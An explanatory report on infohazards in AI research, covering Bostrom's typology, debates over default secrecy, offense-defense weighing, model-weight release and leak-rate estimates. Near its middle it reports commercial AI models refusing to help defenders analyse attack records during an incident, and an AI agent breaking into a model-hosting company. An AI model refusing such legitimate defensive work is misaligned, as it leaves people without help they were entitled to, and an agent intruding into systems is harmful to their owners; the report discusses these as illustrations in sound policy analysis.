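# Infohazards and the management of dangerous knowledge about AI

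## What an infohazard is and what the doctrine tells people to do

An information hazard, usually shortened to infohazard, is a risk that the spread of true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011), and his standard examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. AI safety researchers adopted the term because they meet the problem in their own work. For example, a researcher studying how an AI system learns may discover by accident a way to make it learn faster, and testing whether a system can help build a weapon produces a record of any help it gave.

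Part of the AI safety community turned this worry into a rule, the infohazard doctrine, that people should by default withhold information judged hazardous and share it only with a trusted few. A person can accept that some information is hazardous and still reject the rule. *Information hazard*, a topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, treats the two as separate questions. According to the page, how far people should suppress dangerous information depends partly on moral views (whether knowledge is good in itself, whether restricting liberty is wrong) and partly on what they expect suppression to achieve.

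### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread or possible spread of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm".

Information must be true to count as an infohazard. Bostrom excludes false information because many of the ways it hurts people are obvious. Much supposedly dangerous knowledge about AI consists of untested guesses about what would make a system more capable, and any that are wrong are not infohazards. Beren (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, describes most such ideas as "big, if true" and adds that they usually are not true. Beren, a researcher, entered the field convinced that secrecy was needed and later turned against most of it.

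Information can be a hazard if it might spread and "may" do damage, even if neither ever happens. A document in a locked drawer can therefore be a hazard if someone might copy it. In a 2020 explainer, Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, concluded that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology is an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. Where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, the group preferred the term "potential information hazard". It thought it unhelpful to apply the plain label to, say, all biological research.

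Information can harm people directly or through what somebody does with it. Bostrom imagines a dying mother who is hurt by the news that her only son has been killed in a distant war. A pathogen's genetic sequence, by contrast, does no harm until someone uses it to build the pathogen. Nearly all the infohazards that worry AI safety researchers are of this indirect kind.

The definition covers information that harms anyone, even if it does more good than harm overall. Bostrom counts the harm to a job applicant who loses to a better-informed rival. He also remarks that, from a criminal's point of view, there is an information hazard in the police learning the criminal's location. Calling something an infohazard therefore doesn't specify who would be harmed, which is why some critics think the label mostly marks a conflict of interest.

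### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom's typology has more than thirty kinds of hazard, including film spoilers and embarrassment. The useful part for AI research is his account of the form in which dangerous information spreads.

A data hazard is a danger that comes from specific data, such as the weights of a capable AI model, which are the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without its developer's supervision, even if they understand very little about how the developer made it.

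An idea hazard doesn't require such detail. Bostrom points out that merely demonstrating that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to succeed at it. If an AI laboratory announces that its models improve a great deal when they work longer on a problem before answering, but publishes no code, competitors still learn that the approach is worth pursuing, and a competent team can work out the rest.

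An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to an idea or fact creates a risk, even if the idea or fact is already public. An adversary has countless ways of doing harm and has to find a good one, so pointing out the most potent few makes the search easier. Suppose a safety team collects several hundred published jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), tests them all and posts a ranking. The prompts were already public, but attackers can now see which ones work best. Bostrom adds that defenders' conclusions become more useful to an attacker as the defenders get better at focusing on their worst weaknesses.

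Secrecy can create the same hazard. An adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a book he describes as rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An AI laboratory runs the same risk if it reveals that it is withholding a breakthrough for safety reasons.

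### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom's stated aim is to catalogue the ways true information can do harm. He does not try to weigh those harms against the benefits of information, and he does not argue for withholding information by default. He puts policy analysis "beyond the scope of this paper".

His closing discussion leans, if anything, against suppression. In many cases, he writes, "the best response is no response", because the benefits of information may be so large that society invests too little in finding and spreading it, even after accounting for every hazard. He adds that ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater. When a response is needed, people have milder options than censorship or secrecy. They can spend less on discovering certain things, choose a safer format, or, where partial knowledge is the danger, supply the missing information. He also warns that policies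 restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz's observation in "The Weapon of Openness" that access to deeper secrets brings status among insiders and that many of them draw their power from that access.

Bostrom ends with two possible responses and does not choose between them. Society might think harder about which areas of knowledge to promote, which to leave alone and which perhaps to impede. Or it might stay committed to free inquiry and accept that true information will sometimes cause harm, because attempts to curtail inquiry are dangerous too. Even the first, more restrictive response fits poorly with the doctrine, which has fewer people make the judgement. Because scholars tend to favour their own field, Bostrom would include less prejudiced outsiders in the deliberation and perhaps give democratic processes more say. He is discussing whole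 fields of research, though, and single findings may call for something different.

### The quarrel over the word

Many people, some of whom met the word in fiction, take "infohazard" to mean information that hurts whoever learns it. In July 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of research on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), asked people to use the word only in that sense, in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*. His test was whether the person would say "Don't tell me that." A reader halfway through a novel might pay a penny not to hear the ending, so the ending passes. A cheap way to make nuclear weapons out of household materials fails, because the average person might gain from knowing it, by using the secret or selling it, even though society would rather that nobody knew.

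He was concerned that "infohazard" had picked up "strange and mystical connotations" from its use for knowledge that harms the knower, and that people would attach these to a much more mundane kind of danger. He considered calling the mundane kind "malinfo" or "sociohazard", preferred a reader's suggestion of "outfohazard", and settled on "exfohazard".

One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that people in biodefence already used the broad meaning, that harm to the knower was the rarer sense, and that Bostrom and those who work with his concept should keep the word. Two weeks after the post, *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), from the AI alignment company Conjecture, called the term "underspecified" and said it was used for both meanings. "Exfohazard" has survived alongside "infohazard", and the full title of a 2025 video script, *Can Knowledge Hurt You?*, includes both words. A smaller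 difference is that Bostrom uses "hazard" for the risk, while *Information Hazards*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, which hosted much of this argument, applies the word to the information itself.

The least confusing practice is to keep "infohazard" for Bostrom's broad concept and use a narrower word where the difference matters. A self-infohazard harms the person who learns it, while an exfohazard harms others if it spreads, whether or not it also harms the person who knows it. Hiding a self-infohazard protects the person it is hidden from, who could in principle agree to this, whereas hiding an exfohazard treats that person as a possible source of danger. Beren points out that when you withhold an exfohazard from a colleague, you are in effect saying that you do not trust him with it.

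### The doctrine as five assumptions

The doctrine is about exfohazards, especially findings that would let people build more capable AI sooner. Conjecture named these as the kind it cared about. It assumed that alignment work would occasionally produce them, and it told staff to mark every project as secret, private or public. Stricter proponents would confine almost every idea about AI to private conversation among trusted alignment researchers. They argue that nobody can reliably tell in advance which ideas will make things better, and that far more people are trying to build powerful systems than to make them safe.

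For a rule like this to make anyone safer, five things have to hold:

1. The person who holds dangerous information can recognise it as dangerous.
2. Withholding it reduces harm.
3. The holders can keep it secret for long enough.
4. The few who hold it will judge well what to do with it.
5. Those few are enough to deal with the danger.

The list is a reconstruction based on what withholding by default would need in order to work. Not everyone who defends withholding would accept it, and defenders differ about how firmly each item holds.

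One commenter on *The problem with infohazards as a concept*, a 2023 LessWrong post about Beren's essay, defended the concept but said that people must work out in each case whether secrecy does more harm than good, and that this is generally very hard. Strict proponents conclude from the same difficulty that nearly everything should stay private. Beren would instead let people call a finding an infohazard only if they have strong empirical evidence that it advances AI capabilities more than the median paper at NeurIPS (a leading machine learning conference), works on real systems at scale, is not already known in the field, and has no bearing on safety. Beren still thinks that anyone who finds a way to speed up training a hundredfold should generally keep quiet about it. One problem with these conditions is that to show an idea works at scale, somebody has to do the capabilities research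 (work that makes AI systems able to do more) that the person with the idea was hoping to avoid.

Whether withholding reduces harm depends a good deal on how science advances, which the same thread debates at length. One participant held that whole fields grow out of a few compact ideas that are very hard to find, with Claude Shannon's information theory as the prime example, and that the rest is fairly straightforward application. If AI still has such ideas to discover, a researcher who withholds one might delay a great deal. The reply was that putting a theory into practice is arguably most of the work, and that deep learning succeeded largely because of more computing power and more data. If so, keeping most ideas about AI secret achieves little, because anyone who learned one would still have nearly all the work to do.

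If a handful of people can find the decisive ideas, a small trusted circle might solve alignment on its own. Beren thinks it could not, because requests to assess possible hazards would overwhelm such a group and the people who happen to be prominent early in a field are unlikely to produce most of the insights that field needs.

A commenter on *Publishing alignment research and infohazards* doubted that any vetting or security a research community could set up would keep a secret from a determined government. Researchers would then be sharing their most dangerous findings only with the most capable and dangerous organisations in the world. Delaying everybody else is still worth something, but how long a delay is "long enough" will differ from one danger to the next.

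*My Mental Model of Infohazards*, by the pseudonymous MadHatter (2023), rejects outright the doctrine's claim that withholding information helps. It suggests that nothing can be all that dangerous if literally everyone knows how it works. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments with counterexamples: an easy recipe for novel pandemics, an unpatchable flaw in hospital and power-grid software, and a cheap way to run a human-level AI with uncontrolled aims on a home computer. When pressed on the pandemic recipe, MadHatter fell back on telling the authorities first and then waiting 90 days, "plus or minus a few decades". Since even a committed opponent of secrecy would withhold some information, the disagreement seems to be about whether to share or withhold by default.

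### Three cases

Byrnes chose examples whose answers are meant to be obvious. Most real findings are less clear-cut, and the three invented cases below, which recur throughout this report, are deliberately ambiguous.

The first is a training method. A researcher at a small alignment organisation is studying why a model learns some skills late, and she notices that reordering its training data lets it reach the same performance with about half the computation. She has tried this only on small models. Her code is a data hazard, and the trick itself, which she could explain in two sentences, is an idea hazard. If the method gets out, nobody can issue a fix. She also doesn't know whether the large laboratories already use it.

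Suppose a company uses an AI system to look for errors in a widely used open-source program, and the system finds one that would let an attacker take over any server running it. The maintainers can write a fix within days, but thousands of organisations then have to install it. The exact description of the flaw is a data hazard until they do, and close to harmless afterwards. Even without that description, the news that the program contains a serious flaw is an idea hazard, because anyone with a comparable AI system can use it to search the same code.

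The last case is a biology evaluation in which an outside testing group gives volunteers with little training a set of planning questions about dangerous biology. Some of them use a publicly available AI model and the others have only a web search. Those with the model do markedly better, a difference that testers call uplift. The transcripts of their sessions are a data hazard. The headline result contains no biology, but publishing it would be an attention hazard, since it would steer people with bad intentions towards this model. But the developer, the government and the people who guard against outbreaks need that result to respond.

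## Testing whether withholding a finding would reduce harm

The researcher with the cheaper training method, the company with the software flaw and the biology testers all hold infohazards, information that could do harm if it spread. Withholding it wouldn't necessarily make anyone safer. To judge whether it would, they need to know who would get hurt and by whom, what other people will find out anyway, and whether publication would help attackers more than the people trying to stop them.

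### Who would be harmed, and by whom

In December 2021 Jessica Taylor, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI alignment organisation, argued that talk of infohazards usually points to a conflict between people. She reasoned that true information rarely hurts anyone when people want the same things, but very often does when they want different things, because whatever helps one side can hurt the other.

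Taylor first sorted the 33 types of hazard she counted in Bostrom's paper. Twelve plainly involve adversaries. These include data, idea and attention hazards, the kinds that matter most for AI. Another five cover some adversarial situations, two are ambiguous, and two involve people whose interests diverge in some other way. The remaining twelve mostly depend on people being less than ideally rational, as with film spoilers. She conceded that this count is weak evidence because the paper's examples may not be a fair sample, so she added a theorem.

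The theorem, a standard one in decision theory, is that an ideal reasoner cannot expect to lose by learning something. Someone who must act without knowing the state of the world picks a single act and takes whatever it pays. Someone who learns a fact first can pick the best act for each thing the fact might turn out to be. She is free to ignore what she learns and do what she would have done anyway, so her average payoff cannot fall. In symbols, if u is the payoff, a the act and m the fact,

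E( maxₐ E(u | m) ) ≥ maxₐ E(u),

where E is an average weighted by probability. The left side is the best she can expect if she learns m before acting, and the right side is the best she can expect if she doesn't.

Suppose the world is in one of two equally likely states, and a decision-maker must choose between two acts. Act A yields 10 in the first state and nothing in the second, while act B yields 6 in both. If she doesn't know the state, she expects 5 from A and 6 from B, so she chooses B. If she knows the state, she chooses A in the first and B in the second, which averages 8. Knowing the state is therefore worth 2 to her. If she has an opponent who loses whatever she wins, her knowing the state raises the opponent's expected loss from 6 to 8, so the opponent would pay up to 2 to keep her from learning it.

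She can still be unlucky. Suppose she learns only the result of a test that is right nine times in ten. If the test points to the first state, she chooses A, which is then worth 9 on average, and if it points to the second, she chooses B. Her expected payoff is 7.5, still more than 6. But one time in twenty the test will point to the first state when the world is in the second, and she will get nothing instead of the 6 she would have earned without the test. The theorem allows this because it is about averages.

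The theorem also assumes that nobody else reacts to what she knows. Taylor mentions governments that persecute people for having learned some fact. Those people suffer because the government knows what they know, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

Taylor then looked for a case where people with identical aims all lose by learning something, and the best she could find involved coffee shops. Alice and Bob want to meet but cannot contact each other. Carol's is the only coffee shop they know of, so both go there. Then Derek puts up a billboard for his own shop nearby. If the two shops seem equally good, Alice and Bob each have to guess, and if they guess at random they miss each other half the time. Taylor doubted even this example. If Derek's shop is clearly better, they both go there and are better off, and if it is clearly worse, they both ignore it. So Derek could predictably hurt them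 only if he knew that his shop was about as good as Carol's. Taylor suggested that if he kept quiet in just those cases, his silence would be a clue.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that "secret" is already the word for information that one person doesn't want another to have because it would help the other person and hurt the first. He wanted to reserve the technical term "infohazard" for knowledge that harms the person or group that has it. Taylor answered that Bostrom's definition is broader.

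Dangerous technology is a hard case for both Yudkowsky and Taylor. Yudkowsky's realistic example in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* was the smallpox genome, which he would rather nobody knew, although he didn't expect reading it to affect his own mind. Taylor is right that this involves a conflict, since somebody would have to want to release smallpox for the genome to do harm. But a conflict isn't enough to discredit a secret. Nearly everyone opposes releasing smallpox, and hiding the genome from the few who don't does the rest no great wrong.

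I think her argument is more useful as a working method, because the holder of a secret has to write down who would use the information and against whom, and who would be worse off if it stayed hidden.

Taylor describes a large technology company that did not let its engineers read the GDPR, the European privacy law, and had lawyers write them guidelines instead. The company could say this helped literal-minded engineers, but it also let the company claim it wasn't knowingly breaking the law. Taylor warns that people who can't tell whom a secret harms should suspect that it harms them.

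### What withholding would change

Withholding a finding from an adversary does no good if the adversary already has it. In February 2020, Convergence Analysis built a quick test for individual researchers around this idea. The researcher first judges the information's potency, meaning how many people it could affect, how badly and for how long. If the potency is low, she can publish. If it is high, she judges the counterfactual rarity, which is how unlikely it is that others already have the information or would soon find it themselves. Rarity tends to be high when a discovery takes specialised knowledge, is counterintuitive, or offers little reward to people who look for it.

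The fact that nuclear weapons are possible is potent information, but it isn't rare, so trying to hide it now would be pointless. Convergence Analysis would rather control nuclear materials. A new way to engineer a virus might be both potent and rare, and then the researcher should think about controlling the information itself. Secrecy is only one option. The group's list of responses starts with publishing anyway, if the risks look small beside the benefits, and continues with careful wording, releasing part of the finding, telling only some people, dropping the research, and destroying one's notes.

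Beren Millidge's four conditions for calling an idea an infohazard set a much higher bar than the potency test. He requires a large advance in capabilities, which resembles potency, and he requires that the field not already know the idea, which resembles rarity, except that he counts only people who know it now, while Convergence Analysis also counts those who soon will. He also requires proof that the idea works at scale, which the potency test does not. The difference makes sense given their purposes. A researcher uses the potency test to decide whether to stop and think, and a false alarm wastes an afternoon. Beren is deciding when people may claim to hold an infohazard, and he has often heard such claims made for ideas that had already been in the literature for years, with mixed results.

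An alignment researcher who replied to Beren objected to most of this. He thought the label was the wrong thing to argue about, because the danger depends on exactly what someone says, to whom, and in what setting. People constantly announce the next big idea in AI and are ignored, even when they are right. A prominent scientist who makes the same claim in a keynote lecture, or publishes working code, may well change what others do.

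He also rejected the demand for proof at scale. In a world with aeroplanes but no rockets, he argued, the first rockets would fly worse than any aeroplane, and for a long time they wouldn't fly at all, because someone would still have to invent the fuel. Inventing the fuel would be real progress that no test on aeroplanes could detect. He worried in particular about theoretical neuroscience, where researchers may be working out parts of how the brain learns without building anything impressive. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to judge such partial findings, which is that a piece matters less while many others are missing, and the hardest piece to find matters most.

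The commenter's last objection concerned ideas that have some value for safety. Beren holds that no such idea should be called an infohazard. The commenter would first consider whether capabilities researchers will publish the idea anyway before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society. If they will, he might withhold it and work on something else in the meantime. Little would be lost by this if the idea turned out to be wrong.

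Convergence Analysis treats low rarity, meaning that others will soon find the same thing, as a reason not to bother hiding a finding, while the commenter treats it as a reason to wait. Both have a point. If somebody else will publish in six months, publishing now gives a six-month start both to those who would misuse the idea and to those who would use it for safety. Low rarity therefore reduces both the harm and the benefit of publishing, but it doesn't determine which is larger.

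When estimating a finding's rarity, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, would count the chance that attackers will discover it themselves but not the chance that another research group will publish it. If every group reasoned that another would publish anyway, every group would publish. They say a researcher should instead consider what decision she would want the whole field to make. That is good advice where a few laboratories do most of the relevant work and might follow the same rule. Where thousands of groups could publish, a researcher who holds back alone may achieve very little.

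Rarity also varies between groups of people, and an expert who thinks anyone could work something out is usually thinking of other experts. Lewis and colleagues point out that if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, they probably know the easy discoveries already, and sharing those widely helps everyone else. But if they are many and unskilled, publicising even an easy discovery can be risky, because plenty of them would never have made it.

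### Weighing attackers against defenders

Potency and rarity don't account for the people who could use a finding to protect themselves. A simple way to include them is to multiply the expected number of attacks by the share that defenders fail to block. The numbers below are invented and cover one system over one year.

| Situation | Expected attempts | Share not blocked | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
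| Patchable flaw, published | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.016 |
| Patchable flaw, withheld | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |
| Flaw that is hard to repair, published | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.034 |
| Flaw that is hard to repair, withheld | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

Publication doubles the number of attempted attacks in both cases. With the patchable flaw, it also raises the share that defenders block from 10 per cent to 60 per cent, so publishing slightly reduces harm. If defenders can block only 15 per cent even after publication, publishing nearly doubles the harm. Because attempts double, publication reduces harm only if it more than halves the share of attacks that succeed, which means defenders must be able to block more than 55 per cent.

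A third option, telling the defenders without telling the attackers, may be better than both. If the finder can do this, attempts stay at 0.02, defenders still block 60 per cent, and the expected harm falls to 0.008. This is one reason Lewis and colleagues reject placing every decision on a single scale from openness to secrecy. They argue that how open to be depends on who might use the information as well as on the information itself, and that the aim should be to disclose it in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors.

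In computer security, Anderson proved in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* that opening a system to inspection helps attackers and defenders equally under ideal conditions. Suppose that hiding a program's source code makes an attacker search five times as long for any given flaw. The program's testers had the same difficulty, so they removed fewer flaws and left more for the attacker to find, which cancels out the effect of the longer search.

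The proof assumes that a program has many independent flaws, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one immediately. Anderson was mostly interested in what happens when these assumptions fail. Vendors delay fixes because testing and shipping them costs money, and customers delay installing them because an update may break something. He cites a study in which IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time someone reported them. Flaws can also be related. The cryptographic processors that protect cash machine PINs had existed for about twenty years with little outside attention when researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Secrecy had hidden the weakness from defenders as well, but publication came too late for them to fix it piece by piece.

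Shevlane and Dafoe wrote partly in response to people who applied the lessons of software security directly to AI. In February 2019 OpenAI had held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that generates text, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics argued, as security researchers often do, that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed the model to study. Two master's students reproduced and released a version to make the point. Shevlane and Dafoe answered that these arguments work for software because software is unusually easy to repair. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it.

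In some other fields, publishing a finding does less to help defenders. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb without helping its neighbours build better shelters. A warning may also give doctors little to act on when a virus has no vaccine, as is still the case with HIV.

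Shevlane and Dafoe thought that many misuses of AI would be hard to guard against because they exploit social habits. Criminals had, for example, used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's trust in familiar voices, a useful habit that is very hard to give up. Detection software helps less than one might hope, because an attacker with the same detector could use it to select the fakes it misses. Grover is a model built to write fake news so that researchers could study it. When Grover's developers filtered its articles through their own detector, the ones that got through were harder to catch.

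They also concluded that attackers of intermediate capability, in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", gain most from a publication. Very weak attackers cannot use it, and very strong ones would have made the discovery without help. Which attackers fall in this zone depends on what the researcher releases. A scientific insight mostly helps skilled groups that were already close to it, code helps less skilled ones, and trained weights help people who couldn't afford to train the model. A researcher can therefore decide separately whether to release the insight, the code and the weights.

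They tentatively concluded that publication would harm security more than it helped in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their conceptual argument is supported by examples rather than measurements, and it leaves out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and economic growth. It also depends on AI being used mainly to exploit social habits. When people use AI to attack software, defenders can patch the software, and the older lessons from computer security apply again.

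Withholding a finding can also keep defenders from learning that it poses no new threat. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment was known, but this also limited how many groups could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. Lewis and colleagues conclude that excessive caution can make a risk harder to assess. They also advise that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. Following both pieces of advice requires someone to keep checking whether the hazard is real.

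### Whom withholding delays

So far this section has treated all attackers as having the same rate of attempts. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates sophisticated attackers from opportunistic ones in a mathematical model of whether a laboratory should release the weights of a powerful AI model. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, can steal a withheld model, copy its behaviour or find a foreign substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is freely available. The defenders are scattered software maintainers and organisations, many without the money or connections to find a substitute. Withholding might therefore delay the defenders for longer than the sophisticated attackers it was meant to stop.

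In Commey's model, each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate λ, so its chance of still having none after t years is e^(−λt). If the laboratory releases its AI model at once, a group's expected gain by that date is this chance multiplied by how useful the AI model is to it. At the baseline rates, sophisticated adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders about 1.43. After one year, 39 per cent of the adversaries and 50 per cent of the defenders would still have no substitute. If the AI model is equally useful to both groups, immediate release therefore benefits defenders more.

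Release can still be the wrong choice. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get such a model, so release gives them nearly its full value. Of the other two groups, adversaries can also gain more than defenders. If adversaries take five years on average to find a substitute and defenders take eight months, release adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries as to the defenders. And if a model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, adversaries can gain more from release even when they would have found a substitute sooner than defenders.

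Commey also considers giving selected defenders a head start before a public release. It succeeds only if they deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the release date, so its value depends heavily on how quickly defenders work. If defenders need two years on average to deploy protection and adversaries need three months to find a substitute, Commey's formula gives a one-year head start about an 11 per cent chance of success, and a longer one would barely do better. At the baseline rates, under which defenders deploy in about five months, the chance is roughly 70 per cent.

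To test how much the best policy depends on the inputs, Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of them. Releasing the weights with removable safeguards did best in 43.6 per cent of the combinations, giving defenders a head start in 31.3 per cent, continued control in 18.3 per cent and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is right. Continued control did best in 7.7 per cent of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3 per cent with wider ones. Nobody has measured how quickly real adversaries and defenders find substitutes, and the model leaves out shocks that affect everyone at once, such as a leak.

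Restrictions have held up defenders in at least one real case. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. Commey treats this as an illustration, since nobody recorded how long the refusals delayed the work or how often such refusals happen. It does show that a safeguard can restrict defenders during an emergency, and that they may need an alternative ready in advance.

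### Applying the tests to the three cases

The company with the software flaw has the easiest decision. Attackers would use the flaw against people running the program, who are worse off if they never hear about it. The maintainers can repair it quickly, so the company should tell them first and withhold the details from everyone else until they have a fix, but not indefinitely. If rediscovery raises the expected attempts on the withheld flaw from 0.02 to 0.03, the expected harm of secrecy rises from 0.018 to 0.027, well above the 0.016 from publishing. Once the company has these estimates, it doesn't need to decide whether the flaw counts as an infohazard.

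The researcher with the training method has much less information for estimating whether withholding it would reduce harm. Developers might do harm with her method by building powerful systems sooner, without meaning to hurt anyone. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework can cover careless users as well as attackers, but in this case defenders have no patch to install. Large laboratories have strong reasons to look for savings like hers and may already have found this one. Smaller developers are more likely to be in the Goldilocks zone, since they could use a trick that can be described in two sentences but might never have discovered it themselves.

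Her method is not an infohazard by Beren's conditions, because she has tested it only on small models and the work bears on safety. She should still stop and think under the potency test, because halving the cost of training would matter a great deal if the method worked on large models. A sensible first step is to search the published literature, which reveals nothing. If she finds the method there, she can stop worrying about secrecy. If she doesn't, she could publish what she learned about why some skills appear late and leave out the reordering trick, provided readers couldn't easily infer it. She loses little by waiting a few months, though the case for waiting weakens if other safety researchers need the trick to afford their experiments. The word "infohazard" is useful to her mainly as a reminder to think before she mentions the trick in conversation, since she cannot take it back.

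Distinguishing between kinds of hazard is more useful to the biology testers than the general label. The transcripts could help many people with little skill, so the testers should keep them from the public even if an expert would learn nothing from them. If the testers counted only new technical information, they would put the risk of publishing the headline result at zero. Treating the result as an attention hazard corrects that mistake.

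How much that matters depends on whether anyone can repair the model. If it runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can tighten its safeguards for every user, after which the result is much safer to publish. If people have already downloaded the weights, no one can recall them, and defenders have to strengthen other barriers, such as limits on access to materials. Either way, the testers should promptly tell the developer and the health authorities. They should be warier of the developer's advice about telling the public, since a company whose model has just failed a safety test has commercial reasons to call the result too dangerous to publish.

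## Estimating how long a secret will last

The researcher with the cheaper training method could keep it to herself for a few months, and the company with the software flaw intends to hide the details until the maintainers have a fix. Both plans assume the secret will last that long. MadHatter, the pseudonymous opponent of secrecy who argued with Steven Byrnes about pandemic recipes, thinks no secret shared by two people lasts, and concludes that those who hold one have a duty to publish it.

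### MadHatter's argument

The argument has two premises and three conclusions.

1. Two people can keep a secret only if one of them is dead.
2. Nothing can be very dangerous once literally everyone knows how it works.
3. From the first premise, the number of people who know a secret is stable only at zero, one or everyone.
4. So when a few people share a secret, they make nobody safer, and only gain a head start in power over everyone else.
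5. Anyone who knows an infohazard, and strongly suspects that at least one other person knows it, must therefore publish it after some form of responsible disclosure to the local government.

MadHatter partly concedes that the first premise is weak, writing in a parenthesis that "permanently stable" differs from "stable for a long time" and that other people probably care more about the difference. The difference matters because if a secret leaks after ten years and the defenders needed five to prepare, keeping it did make others safer. The fourth step therefore follows only if the time before the leak is worthless.

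The reader noggin-scratcher challenged the second premise by imagining a backpack-sized bomb that has the force of a million tonnes of explosive and needs only household ingredients. It would still be dangerous if everyone knew the recipe. MadHatter replied that every dangerous process has a rate-limiting step, which holds up the rest, and that governments can regulate that step. Nuclear weapons fit this fairly well, since much of the physics is public and states monitor who buys uranium enrichment equipment. MadHatter admitted that the household bomb would be a counterexample if it were possible, but hoped it wasn't.

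Byrnes designed his pandemic recipe to need only widely available equipment, so that nobody could regulate any step of it. When MadHatter proposed taking it to the CDC, the American public health agency, Byrnes imagined the agency replying that it had worked on pandemic defence for decades and wouldn't finish soon, that it had nothing specific to restrict, and that the best anyone could do was delay the recipe's spread. He couldn't think of a date when publishing it would become sensible. MadHatter took the 90-day deadline from computer security, where it is usual for disclosing flaws, but nobody can protect a whole population from an unknown virus in that time.

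Byrnes then assumed that a person with school biology, six months and $10,000 has almost no chance of making a vaccine-resistant measles today, and asked whether MadHatter would wave a magic wand that raised the chance to 90 per cent. MadHatter preferred a wand that would teach the technique to every government on Earth and give MadHatter's own government the first use of it for as long as that government liked. But many people, though not everyone, would then know the secret, and such an arrangement is unstable according to the third step and useless according to the fourth.

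In a later review of MadHatter's post, Martin Randall sketched what he thought was a better argument for a similar conclusion. He calls a hazard "hard" if it reliably causes catastrophe and nobody can mitigate it, and "soft" if somebody can. He accepts that shared secrets get out, so he reasons that we are already doomed if any hard hazards exist. He adds that a lone discoverer isn't smart enough to tell which kind she has, and that the authorities who could mitigate it don't share her values. On balance he favours responsible disclosure, though he leaves the calculation to the reader.

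Randall's distinction is useful, but it leaves out time. A virus that nobody could stop this year might be manageable in twenty years if vaccine makers can by then respond within weeks. Delay can turn a hard hazard into a soft one, so his second premise holds only if the secret gets out before a remedy is available.

A secret can also end without a leak, if someone else makes the same discovery. To estimate how long it will last, its holder needs to consider both how soon it might leak and how soon someone else might discover it.

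### How often people leak

The best-known attempt to measure leaks comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) wanted to show that far too many people would have to keep quiet to hide a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer. He assumed that each participant has the same small chance of exposing the secret every year, by whistleblowing or by accident, and that one exposure ends it. He estimated that chance from three real scandals: the National Security Agency's (NSA) internet surveillance programme, PRISM; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin became available; and the FBI's unsound forensic tests.

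| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

Grimes calculated the last column by assuming that each scandal had at least a 50 per cent chance of being exposed by the time it was. At the lowest of the three rates, a secret would have a 5 per cent risk of exposure if 2,531 people kept it for five years, or if 125 people kept it for a century. For fifty AI researchers keeping a secret for two years, the risk would be about 0.04 per cent at that rate and about 2.4 per cent at the FBI rate.

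Those figures seem low. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, remarked that if people really talked so little we wouldn't have a word for gossip. Much of the problem is the head counts. Grimes deliberately used the largest plausible numbers to favour the conspirators, and for PRISM he counted the agency's whole staff. Robbins thought the true number might have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, the leak rate is a hundred times higher. The FBI figure is just as sensitive to the head count. Only 28 examiners worked on the hair comparisons at the centre of the scandal, and Grimes's formula with 28 people gives 0.0044 leaks per person per year, about eighteen times his estimate.

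Another problem has the opposite effect. All three secrets came out, so the data include none that people managed to keep, as Robbins points out. Grimes acknowledged that this might make his rates too high, but he expected his cautious choices elsewhere to outweigh it. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) that Grimes's case does not succeed and that at least some types of conspiracy do not tend to fail.

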